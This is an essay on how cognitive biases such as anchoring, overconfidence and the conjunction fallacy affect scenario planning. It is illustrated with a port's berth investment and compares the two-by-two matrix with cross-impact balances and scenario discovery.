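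| Choosing two outcomes | People take the worst case they remember as the limit | Both outcomes stay near the base case | A deliberately extreme first suggestion pulls the range outwards |
| Rating drivers | A driver with many notes looks important | The first ratings influence later ones | A recent shock reminds people of a real risk |
| Writing the stories | Unlisted drivers keep their present values | Writers barely adjust background figures | Vivid detail makes an unfamiliar future easier to imagine |

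If a number from a wheel of fortune can shift an estimate, a facilitator can also use an anchor on purpose. For example, the port's group might describe fifteen years without growth before looking at the forecast.

Schirrmeister and colleagues expect scenario work to correct biases better if facilitators know about the biases and adapt the method to them. Fraunhofer ISI, the German research institute where they developed their approach, applies such measures in all three phases of its process: opening up the range of possibilities, developing the scenarios and using them for strategy. Its description gives no figures on how well the measures work.

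Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, tested individual steps of intuitive logics. Volunteers read a short account of an organisation, such as a zoo or a confectionery company, that described either a high or a low threat, and then listed driving forces. Those who read the high-threat version tended to produce fewer ideas, though not on every measure. Crawford calls this anchoring, but the threat description did not give a starting value for any driver, and the effect was on how much people listed. The result is better evidence that what a group reads beforehand can influence its list. Crawford also notes the lack of control conditions, so it is hard to tell whether the high threat discouraged ideas or the low threat encouraged them.

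### When the recent trend is a good guide

A planner could reply that starting from the recent trend is sensible because it is often the best predictor available, and much of the evidence supports this. Tversky and Kahneman themselves describe such mental shortcuts as generally "quite useful", and the participants who extended straight lines did so accurately. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016) argue in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking* that intuitive logics should make more use of the past. They note that the causes of the 2008 crash had many parallels with those of the Great Depression, but accept that important events may have no precedent.

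But the best single forecast can be a poor guide to the ends of an axis. Suppose the region's trade has grown by 3 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points from year to year. Suppose also that each year's growth is independent of the last and that the long-run average will not change. The average over fifteen years then has a standard deviation of 5 divided by the square root of 15, or about 1.3 points. It has an 80 percent chance of falling between 1.35 and 4.65 percent, but only about a 30 percent chance of falling between 2.5 and 3.5. The port's group would be right to start at 3 percent, but the average would have about a 70 percent chance of falling outside its axis. At 1.35 percent growth with a competitor next door, the port handles about 920,000 containers and does not need a new berth.

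The true range is probably wider, because good and bad years tend to come in runs and the long-run average can shift. Schoemaker calls looking at the past a "two-edged sword". It may tie people to old trends, but seeing how much the past varied can also help them write broader scenarios. A group could therefore calculate how much a driver has varied over earlier periods before anyone suggests an end point.

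A more serious problem is that most of these experiments tested people working alone, often for a few seconds or minutes, on questions that had no consequences for them. A planning team has weeks, members who disagree and perhaps an experienced facilitator. Crawford found the biases strongest in people who did not expect to justify their work to a group. Crawford also cites Yaniv (2011), which found that the wording of a problem had less influence when people worked with dissimilar information. Both results suggest that a mixed group whose members have to defend their choices would do better than the laboratory participants.

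Other evidence is less encouraging. Paying participants did not remove anchoring, and the mechanics' experience helped them only partly. Bradfield's students and the Dutch futurists also narrowed their range of futures, even though they could consult experts. But none of these studies tested a mixed group with a facilitator trained to look for missing drivers and ranges that are too narrow.

Such a test would be simple to design but expensive to run, since each workshop yields only one pair of end points. Researchers could give many groups the same question, put a growth figure on the first note for half of them, and compare the end points the groups choose. Language models can now draft a set of scenarios in minutes, so researchers could run the same comparison on them hundreds of times. Models might list more drivers than a tired group does, but they learn from published text, so their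 lists could also favor heavily reported subjects. The results would show whether planners should trust a model's list or range, but not how a group of people would behave.

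## Overconfidence, and whether writing scenarios reduces it

Availability affects which drivers a group lists, overconfidence affects which of those it treats as certain, and anchoring affects how far it lets the others vary. Psychologists detect overconfidence by checking people's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

In laboratory studies from the 1970s, people answered factual questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. They were right more often when they felt surer, but usually less often than they expected. Forecasters of real events can do better. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest, sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, in which volunteers gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether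 Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Their forecasts were well calibrated overall, and worst when they claimed 100 percent certainty. Those claims were right only about 70 percent of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90 percent of the time in the last fifth. Planners sort drivers at the start of a horizon of ten or twenty years, so the early figure is probably the better guide for them, although the tournament's questions stayed open for only 102 days on average.

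The tournament used the Brier score, which penalizes false certainty. It adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, so zero is perfect and two is the worst possible score. For events that happen 70 percent of the time, a forecaster who calls each one 70 percent likely scores 0.42 on average, and one who says 50 percent scores 0.50. A forecaster who calls them all certain scores 0.60, which is worse than saying 50 percent every time.

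*Known Unknowns* (2015) argues that overconfidence often comes from neglecting missing evidence, whereas earlier researchers had mostly blamed a biased reading of the evidence people have. Both could happen in a workshop. The port's group had decades of trade figures in front of it but nothing to remind it of what the figures omitted, such as whether manufacturers planned to move their factories.

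### From "likely" to "certain"

In a two-by-two matrix, a driver either varies or stays fixed. A driver that the group considers 90 percent likely to stay on course is therefore held fixed, just like the crane operators' ages. This can happen without overconfidence, since the group may be right about the 90 percent and still write the driver into every story. If the true figure was 75 percent, overconfidence adds a second error.

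Either error grows quickly with the number of drivers. Suppose the port's group treats six drivers as settled, including trade growth, the dredging money and the rail link to the port. The group would be right about all six with these probabilities:

| Probability that each driver holds | If the six are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
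| 75 percent | 0.18 | 0 | 0.75 |

If a group is 90 percent sure of each of six independent drivers and is perfectly calibrated, the chance that all six hold is 0.9^6, or about 53 percent. There is then almost an even chance that at least one assumption shared by all four stories will fail. If the true chance for each driver is 75 percent, the chance that all six hold is 0.75^6, or about 18 percent, and the group overestimates it by 35 points.

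Drivers are rarely independent, so the other two columns matter too. At 90 percent, each driver fails in a tenth of possible futures. If no two ever fail together, at least one fails in six tenths of futures, and the chance that all six hold is 0.40. If all six always fail together, that chance is 0.90. A deep recession could stop trade growth, empty the dredging budget and delay the rail link together, so the port's true figure is probably above 0.53.

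The confidence a slow-moving driver deserves also depends on the subject. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where expertise gave no advantage even in shorter forecasts. As a rough check, a planning group could give little weight to specialists' certainty about the next fifteen years if those specialists can't beat generalists at predicting the next few.

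### Why a story feels likelier than its parts

Writing a scenario turns separate judgements into a story, and people often judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, because two events together can never be more probable than either one. Tversky and Kahneman tested professional forecasters for it at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate for both events was about three times the estimate for the suspension alone, even though the suspension could also have happened without an invasion.

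The invasion gave a cause for the suspension, which made the suspension easy to imagine. Kahneman and Tversky called this effect the simulation heuristic. According to McKiernan, the more easily people can construct a scenario of an event, the more probable they judge it to be. McKiernan adds that researchers have done little with the idea outside the study of mental disorders, so how strongly it affects judgments in planning workshops is mostly a guess.

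In one version of the port's story of competition, the neighbouring port raises the money for its terminal, finishes it on time, and attracts a large shipping line. Other lines follow, and the port loses a quarter of its traffic. If each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has a probability of about 33 percent (0.8⁵). A reader who checks each step will find it likely and may conclude that the ending is likely too. It is reasonable to care about causes, because a good causal explanation does make the next step more likely, but every added step still lowers the probability of the whole story, however natural the step seems.

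Wright and Goodwin conclude that building scenarios may by itself give people unwarranted confidence in their ability to anticipate the future. If participants make their stories from beliefs they already hold, the stories will strengthen those beliefs. The students filmed in Bradfield's study, for example, kept trusting their own causal links after their teacher questioned those links. Wright and Goodwin suggest writing several stories with different causes so that no single one dominates. They also warn that participants may dismiss events that none of the causal chains leads to. Writing several stories would not prevent this if they all left out the same event.

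### Schoemaker's students and a conflicting experiment

Some scenario planners hope to make use of this weakness. If a detailed story makes an unlikely future feel likelier, a set of unlikely stories might persuade an overconfident manager to take a wider range of futures seriously. Schoemaker (1993) concluded in *Multiple Scenario Development* that the psychological benefit of scenario planning seems to come from using some biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract others, such as overconfidence.

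Schoemaker had MBA students choose issues that mattered to them at work or at home, forecast quantities such as a profit margin or market share, and put a confidence range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. But the study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges only because they had thought about the question again.

The result also depended on the kind of scenario. According to Crawford, who reviewed 16 publications on scenarios and bias, students who wrote a high and a low story about extreme events gave narrower ranges afterwards. Schoemaker explained this by saying that the extreme stories were hard to believe. A facilitator who asks for outcomes that the group finds absurd may therefore narrow the group's ranges instead of widening them. In two further experiments, the students held inconsistent beliefs. They committed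 the conjunction fallacy, and they assumed that events moved together more closely than was mathematically possible.

In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 psychology undergraduates read one short scenario, two, or none. They then forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago or the population of the world over the next fifty years, and rated their confidence. Reading any scenario made them more confident than reading none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one, although the usual argument for writing several is that they prevent overconfidence.

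These results are less opposed to Schoemaker's than they look, because the two experiments partly measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek asked for both a confidence rating and a range of possible values. Participants who had read both a high and a low scenario gave wider ranges, even though their ratings had gone up. These findings are compatible, since a person can feel surer about a wider range. Still, the high and low stories narrowed the ranges in Schoemaker's experiment and widened them here, and nobody has settled why. Schoemaker's students had at least a week to write about their own concerns, while Kuhn and Sniezek's participants spent less than an hour reading about public issues.

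More confidence is a fault only if accuracy does not rise with it, and nobody could score forecasts for the 2040s. Schnaars and Topol (1987) ran an older experiment with students and corporate planners, and later told them how far wrong their forecasts had been. By Crawford's account, participants who had read several scenarios were more confident than those who had read none, but they were no more accurate and were just as surprised by their errors. This is fairly direct evidence that reading scenarios can increase overconfidence.

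### Probabilities that add up to 158 percent

Philip Tetlock ran scenario exercises with political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts considered how Canada might break up or stay together, and how the Japanese economy might develop. They estimated the probability of each outcome before and after imagining in detail how it might happen. According to Econlib (2006), their probabilities added up to about 100 percent beforehand, as they should. After the Canadian exercise, the average expert's total was 158 percent.

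The excess over 100 percent came from imagining each possibility vividly and losing sight of the others. For example, an expert might give 70 percent to a united Canada, 50 percent to the departure of Quebec alone and 38 percent to a wider break-up. Dividing each figure by 1.58 brings the total to 100, with about 44, 32 and 24 percent for the three outcomes. This correction makes the figures consistent but not necessarily accurate. The exercise had led the experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, so it made their forecasts less accurate as well as inconsistent.

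Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain everything through one big theory, and foxes, who combine many ideas and question their own. Foxes usually forecast better. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book of the same title, LeCompte reports that scenario exercises misled foxes more than hedgehogs, experts on a subject more than other professionals, and people imagining change more than people imagining continuity. LeCompte calls the evidence on lost accuracy limited. Even so, the people a facilitator would most like to have in the room may be the easiest to mislead.

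These experts took too many possibilities seriously, which is the opposite of the error made by a group that leaves trade growth the same in every story. The effect applied only to possibilities they had imagined, so a workshop that writes two detailed stories about a competitor and none about flat trade could make its participants give too much weight to the competitor without changing their view of trade. No experiment has tested this, but it follows naturally from Tetlock's result.

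### Students with a facilitator, and experts at a port

Meissner and Wulf (2013), who had helped devise the one-to-ten rating scheme for drivers, studied the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains instead of losses. Students worked in groups with a facilitator for a day. Some went through a full scenario process, some through part of one and some through conventional strategic planning, while a control group did none of these. According to Crawford's summary, the full process reduced the framing effect more than the partial one, which may have been no better than doing nothing. That is a reason to distrust shortened workshops, but people who are less susceptible to framing are not necessarily less overconfident. The students who completed the full process also rated their decisions more highly, which could mean that they made better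 decisions or only that they were more confident in them.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three workshops at American transport agencies, with company executives, government planners and other invited experts. Participants were given a list of possible investments over a thirty-year horizon, such as highways, rail lines and ports. For each one, they said whether the agency should make it and how sure they were. They then spent a morning working with one scenario and an afternoon comparing it with the others, and answered the same questions again.

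One workshop took place at an ocean port and covered 15 investments. The researchers could compare 285 pairs of answers from before and after all the scenarios:

| Confidence in the recommendation | Judgements before | Judgements after |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 51 | 51 |
| 90 to 100 percent | 63 | 52 |
| 80 to 90 percent | 45 | 71 |
| 50 to 80 percent | 106 | 93 |
| An even chance | 20 | 18 |
| Average confidence | 0.811 | 0.814 |

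Almost 70 percent of the individual judgements changed, but average confidence hardly moved because some experts became surer and others less sure. The direction depended on the scenario, so the experts were responding to the stories. After the morning session, 39 of the 62 changed judgements about investments that had proved useful in the expert's scenario became more favourable, and 48 of the 70 about wasteful investments became less favourable.

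Experts who began by feeling certain changed only about 36 percent of their judgements, half the general rate of 71 percent. This could mean that scenarios have least effect on the beliefs people hold most firmly, which would matter to anyone sorting drivers, or it may be an artefact of the scale, as Phadnis and colleagues point out. An expert who is already certain that the port should build something cannot become more favourable. Roughly half of all the changes went in each direction, so blocking one direction would by itself cut the rate from 71 percent to about 36.

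At the third workshop, held at a federal agency, 27 experts said which kind of investment strategy they preferred. The share of answers favouring the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 percent. Scenarios may therefore lead people to hedge more without making them feel less sure, which is useful in itself. But the study had no control group, and the experts were not accountable for their recommendations. Nobody will know for decades whether an average confidence of 0.81 was too high.

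### Training people to use scenarios

In the best-controlled test, which was part of the forecasting tournament, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to 45 minutes of scenario training, 45 minutes of probability training, or neither. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures and consider more possibilities. It also taught them not to overpredict change or give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent, an error that Tetlock, a co-author, had found earlier. Probability training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

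Scenario training improved accuracy over a year of forecasting, and probability training improved it more. In the first week of a question, volunteers who worked alone averaged a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.44 without training, 0.41 after scenario training and 0.40 after probability training. The gains are small, but the training took less than an hour. Both kinds of training also reduced overconfidence. This is the strongest evidence that thinking in scenarios can help, although the scenario training also taught rules about probability that most workshops don't.

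Asking people for more probabilities may not reduce overconfidence. Hu and Simmons (2019) ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Some participants also estimated the probability of every possible outcome, which earlier research had suggested would make people less overconfident. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, it usually made them more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. A planning group that assigns probabilities to possible rates of trade growth might likewise put most of the probability around 3 percent and feel more certain of that figure.

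### What the experiments can say about sorting drivers

The experiments found mixed effects, so writing or reading several scenarios does not reliably cure overconfidence. Confidence rose in the two studies where participants read scenarios under controlled conditions, and the field experts' average confidence stayed the same. Schoemaker's ranges widened in some conditions and narrowed in others, while the tournament volunteers improved. Crawford found that differences between the studies' methods seemed to affect confidence more than whether people had seen one scenario, several or none. The studies had little in common, ranging from students reading a paragraph to executives spending a day on a thirty-year investment plan.

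These studies all measured judgement during or after work with scenarios, not how people decide beforehand which drivers should be the same in every scenario. In several of them, the researchers wrote the scenarios, so the participants never made that decision. The idea that overconfidence makes groups treat too many drivers as certain is therefore still an inference from general research on calibration.

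Another finding suggests why scenarios might do little to reduce overconfidence about a driver that does not vary. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming either the best or the worst case. Their forecasts depended on whether they had also seen the opposite case, which should have made no difference. People evidently judge one scenario by comparing it with another. When a driver is the same in all four stories, readers see no alternative that would prompt them to wonder whether it could turn out differently.

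### The reply that scenarios are not forecasts

Scenario planners could object that calibration is the wrong test, because a group that never claimed its stories were likely cannot be overconfident about them. The intuitive logics method avoids probabilities because nobody can estimate them reliably for rare or unprecedented events. Wright and Goodwin add that any one detailed scenario has an "infinitesimal likelihood" of coming true, because it combines so many outcomes.

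This defence works well for drivers that vary between stories. The port's group wrote two stories in which the neighbour's terminal opens and two in which it does not, and did not need to say which was likelier. (Some guides do advise choosing scenarios of roughly equal probability, which requires estimating probabilities.) The defence works less well for drivers that are the same in every story, because no story contains the alternative.

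Suppose the port would gain 100 million euros from building the berth if trade grows and lose 200 million if trade stays flat. If *q* is the probability of flat trade, the expected gain in millions is 100 × (1 − *q*) − 200 × *q*, so the berth is worth building only when *q* is below one third. If the probability of flat trade is 5 percent, the port can expect to gain 85 million euros, and if it is 50 percent, the port can expect to lose 50 million.

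The group does not make this calculation. Trade grows in all four of its stories, so it builds the berth whether its members privately put the chance of flat trade at 5 percent or 50 percent. Even if they say they are not making forecasts, they are deciding as if that chance were near zero.

A writer can fix a driver without making this mistake. Some drivers make no difference to the decision. If the berth paid off equally well with or without a new rail link, assuming the link in every story would do no harm. A writer may also have good practical reasons to fix an important driver, since four stories cannot vary everything. The stories are then conditional, and the writer can say so by opening each of them with "if regional trade keeps growing by 3 percent a year". A general notice that scenarios are not predictions is not enough, because it applies equally to every driver and does not identify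 the one the port's berth depends on. With the condition stated, the port's managers would still need a separate plan for flat trade, but they would know that the four stories did not include one.

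## What the two-by-two matrix does to the other drivers, and the alternatives

If the port's group opens every story with "if regional trade keeps growing by 3 percent a year", it admits the assumption, but all four stories still share it. This problem comes partly from the people in the group and partly from the matrix. A group with perfect judgement would list every driver, rate each one correctly and set ranges as wide as the evidence requires. It would never settle on an axis because time was running out, as one of Bradfield's groups did. Any trouble it still had fitting its views into a two-by-two matrix would come from the matrix.

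### Four combinations out of 1,024

Suppose the group has ten important drivers with two possible outcomes each. The outcomes can combine in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways, and a matrix contains four of them, about 0.4 percent. This small share is a weak objection to the matrix, because nobody could plan with 1,024 stories. Trutnevyte and colleagues cite a well-known estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, so any set of scenarios that people can compare will leave out nearly all the combinations. It matters more how the group treats the eight drivers that are not axes.

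It can do three things with each of them:

- Fix the driver, so that it has the same outcome in all four stories.
- Attach it to an axis, so that it changes whenever the axis does. The port's group did this when it merged emission rules with new fuels.
- Drop it, which usually has the same effect as fixing it at its present value.

Wright and Goodwin point out that the group might have written quite different scenarios if it had built them around the drivers left off the axes.

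Whether the other drivers are fixed or attached makes a large difference. Ten drivers form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, which gives 180 pairings. A plan may fail because of a single pairing, such as flat trade combined with a new competitor, so it is useful to count how many pairings appear in at least one story.

| Treatment of the eight other drivers | Pairings that appear, out of 180 |
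|---|---|
| All fixed | 64 |
| Four attached to each axis | 140 |
| Three attached to one axis, two to the other, three varied diagonally | 156 |

A driver varies diagonally if it has one outcome in two opposite corners of the matrix and the other outcome in the remaining two. Statisticians use the same pattern to test three factors in four experiments. The port's group could assume flat trade in story 1 (the neighbour's terminal opens, fuels change fast) and story 4 (no terminal, fuels change slowly), and 3 percent growth in the other two. The existing quays are enough when trade is flat, so the berth that passed all four tests would fail in stories 1 and 4, and the group would not have written a fifth story.

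Fixing all eight drivers is therefore mostly a fault in how groups use the matrix. The matrix itself becomes a limit at the fourth driver, because four stories can split evenly in only three ways. A fourth driver that differs between two stories and the other two has to move in step with one of the first three. Even a perfect group would need more stories to avoid this. Larger grids are possible, and the British renewable energy study of 1994 crossed three discount rates with six types of scenario to get 18. The diagonal pattern also requires the writers to explain why trade is flat in exactly those two stories, and the explanation may feel forced.

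### Broad headings

A group that has to reduce many drivers to two axes is tempted to give the axes broad names. A guide from the United Nations' development agency, UNDP, gives the example of crossing the pace of technological adoption (fast or slow) with the level of social cohesion (high or low). "Technological adoption" covers both things already on their way, such as equipment that companies have ordered, and things nobody can foresee, such as whether the public will trust a new product. Wright and Goodwin observe that clustering drivers usually produces axes like this, which mix predetermined elements with critical uncertainties.

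Giving two outcomes to an axis that mixes certain and uncertain drivers causes two errors. The first is to vary something that is already settled. Suppose shipyards have firm orders for 150 ships that will run on new fuels and serve the port's region, on top of the 100 already there. Barring cancellations, those ships will arrive whether the fuel axis is set to "fast" or "slow", so a writer who keeps the slow scenario near 100 ships is wrong. The second error is to make the uncertain drivers move together, although governments could tighten the rules while shipowners found ways to keep burning oil. Three uncertain drivers with two outcomes each can combine in eight ways, and the axis allows only two of them.

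The practitioner's guide *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* warns that yes-or-no labels on the axes tend to produce a good scenario, a bad one and the status quo. It recommends making the two ends of each axis different in kind and describing each end with three or four short points instead of one word. This probably makes better stories, but it also ties three or four drivers to each axis, so a group that follows the advice should check that those drivers belong together.

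### Why the axes must be independent

Crossing two drivers makes sense only if either outcome of one can occur with either outcome of the other. Suppose the neighbour's terminal and the switch to new fuels each have an even chance. If they are independent, each quadrant has a probability of 25 percent. But if the neighbour's investors mainly want to sell new fuels, there might be a 90 percent chance that both happen or neither does. Those two quadrants would then have a probability of 45 percent each, and the other two 5 percent each. If the group worked equally on all four, half of its effort would go to scenarios with a combined probability of 10 percent.

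An unlikely quadrant can still deserve a story if the future it describes would do great damage. But a group that discovers late that its axes are linked usually drops the quadrant that seems illogical, as Bradfield's students did, and is left with something close to a single axis. The perfect group would have this problem too if its two most important uncertainties were linked. It would have to choose a less important driver for the second axis or give up the matrix.

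### Working backwards from an extreme result

Wright and Goodwin published the best-known version of this critique in 2009. They list eight things a planning method should do when the future is hard to predict. Scenario planning, applied correctly, does several of them, including using near-certainties and raising possibilities that people would prefer to ignore. But they argue that it can fail to challenge the group's existing worldview and to prevent overconfidence in a narrow range of futures. For example, a set of scenarios may have economic growth running from −1 to 4 percent without anyone knowing whether growth could fall outside that range.

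They blame the habit of reasoning forwards from today's drivers, and propose starting from the organisation's objectives instead:

1. List the main objectives, and estimate the best and worst results the organisation could get.
2. List the drivers that affect those results.
3. Make the best and worst results more extreme, and ask whether any behaviour of the drivers, or any driver not yet on the list, could bring them about.
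4. If the answer is yes, extend the range again. If it is no, write down the reasons and stop.
5. Find the drivers, or combinations of drivers, that do most to widen the range, and build the scenarios from those.

Their example is a London taxi firm that wants high profits and worries about the speed of the underground. If measurements over many months showed stable journey times, a planner would be tempted to treat them as settled. The owners instead work backwards, asking what would change demand dramatically. Without new investment, a 30-minute journey is very unlikely to fall to 20 minutes within a few years, but it could easily become much longer if terrorism led to bag searches at stations.

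The worst result in the port's four stories is 1.17 million containers. A facilitator could ask how traffic might fall to one million, and the group would find that trade growth of 1.9 percent a year is low enough if the neighbour's terminal opens. A fall to 750,000 would require flat trade. If the facilitator then asks about 300,000, someone may remember that large ships can reach the quays only while the state pays for dredging. Nobody had written a note about that driver, but an extreme result can bring it to mind because the listed drivers cannot fully explain such a result.

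This is a sensible procedure, but Wright and Goodwin illustrate it without testing it. They acknowledge that people who reason backwards from a failure still overlook many causes, as the fault-tree experiments found. They suggest keeping a separate list of dangers that do not follow from any present trend, such as natural disasters and malicious rumours. Since no list will be complete, they advise choosing options that an organisation can scale up or down, spread over different technologies or insure. The port, for example, might build half a berth.

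### The case for keeping the matrix

In *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* (2014), Rafael Ramirez and Angela Wilkinson argue that practitioners read the matrix either as a grid or as frames, and that each reading has advantages and drawbacks. In a grid, each quadrant stands for one definite combination of outcomes, while frames leave room for many futures inside a quadrant. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* illustrates the grid with axes labelled yes or no and on or off, and the frames with axes labelled more or less and darker or lighter.

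The difference weakens the argument from the 1,024 combinations. If the matrix only frames a conversation, nobody is claiming that its quadrants represent the possible futures, and a group can put flat trade into whichever quadrant it likes. Wright and Goodwin accept part of this defence. They describe scenario planning as a way for people to reason together, and think it makes threats harder to deny, especially when outsiders or an independent facilitator are present. The matrix is also easy to explain, which matters a lot to busy managers. *The Current state of scenario development* complains that consultants use little else, but still calls it a very good technique.

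The evidence that the matrix helps conversation is mixed, since the futurists whom van 't Klooster and van Asselt followed disagreed even about the purpose of the axes. The defence also applies only to groups that stop at conversation. Once the port's managers approve a berth because it passes a test against the four stories, they are using the matrix as a grid, whatever the facilitator intended.

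### Cross-impact balances

Two other methods let a group postpone the decision about which drivers to fix. One is cross-impact balances, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006. Experts rate each influence of one driver on another from −3 (strongly restricting) to +3 (strongly promoting), and a computer then searches every combination of outcomes for those that fit the ratings. Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, report that an analysis usually has 10 to 20 drivers with two to four outcomes each.

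A miniature version for the port needs only three drivers, and trade growth is now one of them. The group might give these ratings, where each row is a cause and each column is an effect:

| If this happens | Trade grows | Trade flat | Terminal opens | No terminal | Fuels fast | Fuels slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade grows | | | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Trade flat | | | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
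| Terminal opens | +2 | −2 | | | 0 | 0 |
| No terminal | −2 | +2 | | | 0 | 0 |
| Fuels fast | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Fuels slow | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | | |

The group thinks that growing trade attracts investors to the neighbour's terminal, that the terminal brings trade to the region, and that new fuels make shipping slightly more expensive. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, state the rule for combining such ratings. In a given combination, the score of outcome *l* of driver *j* is the sum of the ratings it receives from the other drivers' outcomes. The combination is consistent if every driver's chosen outcome scores at least as high as that driver's alternatives.

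Suppose the chosen outcomes are "trade grows", "terminal opens" and "fuels fast". "Trade grows" receives +2 from the terminal and −1 from the fuels, a total of +1, against −1 for "trade flat". "Terminal opens" scores +2 against −2, and "fuels fast" scores +1 against −1. Each chosen outcome scores higher than its alternative, so the combination is consistent. If trade grows but the terminal does not open, "terminal opens" still scores +2, so the combination is inconsistent and the computer rejects it.

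Two of the eight combinations pass: growing trade with an open terminal and fast fuels, and flat trade with no terminal and slow fuels. The first is the only one of the port's four original stories to pass, and the second is a flat-trade future the group had never written. The port needs the berth only in the first, so building it is no longer a safe choice. If trade had grown in every combination that passed, the group could have treated growth as settled and pointed to the ratings that led to that result.

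The result depends heavily on the ratings, though. If the group decides that trade has no effect on fuels and changes those ratings from 1 to 0, four combinations pass instead of two. An overconfident group can still produce false certainty by rating its favourite influences too strongly, and the arithmetic may make the result look more scientific than it is. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues report this concern among seven challenges that users have described. Another is that experts who must agree on a rating may simply vote.

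Comparisons of cross-impact balances with intuitive logics are encouraging but limited. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) applied cross-impact balances to the four storylines of the United Nations' climate science panel. They found that the storylines differed widely in consistency and underrepresented futures with very high carbon emissions. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues cite this and a few other cases as signs that the method regularly finds futures that intuitive groups miss. Weimer-Jehle invented the method, and finding more futures does not mean that a planner will choose better. Still, the omission of high-emission futures matters for climate planning.

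The main drawback is the time the ratings take. Fifteen drivers with three outcomes each form more than 14 million combinations, which a computer can handle, but they also need 1,890 ratings, or more than 31 hours of discussion at a minute each. This keeps the list short, so somebody still decides which drivers get into the matrix, and the rest are fixed by default. *Systematically linking qualitative elements of scenarios across levels, scales, and sectors* reports that a full search can become infeasible beyond a few dozen drivers, and proposes splitting one large matrix into several linked ones.

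Ross and Ross used a language model to save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulated a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition, who chose 15 drivers and debated the ratings. The researchers kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts. The simulated experts also gave each rating a confidence code from 1 to 5. The computer then drew ratings at random around the agreed values, varying them more where confidence was low and for later years. This helps counter overconfidence, because doubts about a rating carry through to the results. But one model supplied all five opinions, so the whole panel probably shares its blind spots. Ross and Ross call the exercise a proof of concept and note that the method still does not represent a sudden break in how the system works.

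Other researchers use the method to check assumptions rather than to write stories. Song, Zhang and Lu, in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*, recommend using it to screen assumptions before running an energy model, since modellers often combine political and technical assumptions without asking whether they can occur together.

### Scenario discovery

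Unlike cross-impact balances, scenario discovery starts from the plan the organisation is considering. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, define a scenario in this method as a set of future states of the world in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. Scenario discovery is part of robust decision making, an approach developed at RAND in which analysts look for plans that do acceptably well across many futures rather than best in the most likely one.

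For the port, the plan is to build the berth, and it fails if traffic in 2041 is within the 1.1 million containers that the existing quays can handle. The analysts would then work as follows:

1. Give every driver in the model a wide range, without deciding which ones are certain. Here trade growth takes the seven whole-number values from −1 to 5 percent, the terminal opens or does not, and fuels change fast or slowly.
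2. Calculate the result for every combination, which makes 28 runs.
3. Mark the runs in which the plan fails. With the terminal open, the berth is unnecessary at 2 percent growth or less. Without it, the berth is unnecessary at 0 percent or less. That makes 12 failures.
4. Search for a short description of the failures. Real projects have thousands of runs and use statistical algorithms that find clusters.
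5. Change the plan to reduce the failures, and run the model again.

Two descriptions are possible. "Growth of 2 percent or less" covers all 12 failures, but also four runs in which the berth is needed. "Growth of 2 percent or less, and the terminal opens" covers eight of the failures and no successes. Analysts have to trade off how many failures a description captures against how many successes it includes. Either description would serve as a scenario, and slow trade is central to both.

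The value of building the berth depends on trade growth, which the group had fixed, and not on the speed of the fuel switch, which had its own axis in the matrix. The group sorted its drivers before it knew which ones its plan depended on, while the analysts sort them afterwards.

Scenario discovery needs a model, and whatever the model leaves out is still fixed by default, as the dredging money is in the 28 runs. The ranges also matter, because testing trade growth only from 2.5 to 3.5 percent would have hidden nearly all the failures. The 12 failures in 28 runs do not imply a 43 percent chance of failure, because the analysts spaced the runs evenly without asking which were more likely.

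### How the methods compare in experiments

Evidence on any kind of scenario planning was scarce until recently. Phadnis and colleagues searched for experiments on whether it changes managers' judgement and found three, all with students. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to a comparative test of scenarios as decision aids. Participants had to recommend a fishery management strategy that would meet several objectives under great uncertainty. They all used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many options, but one version presented the future as scenarios and the other as forecasts.

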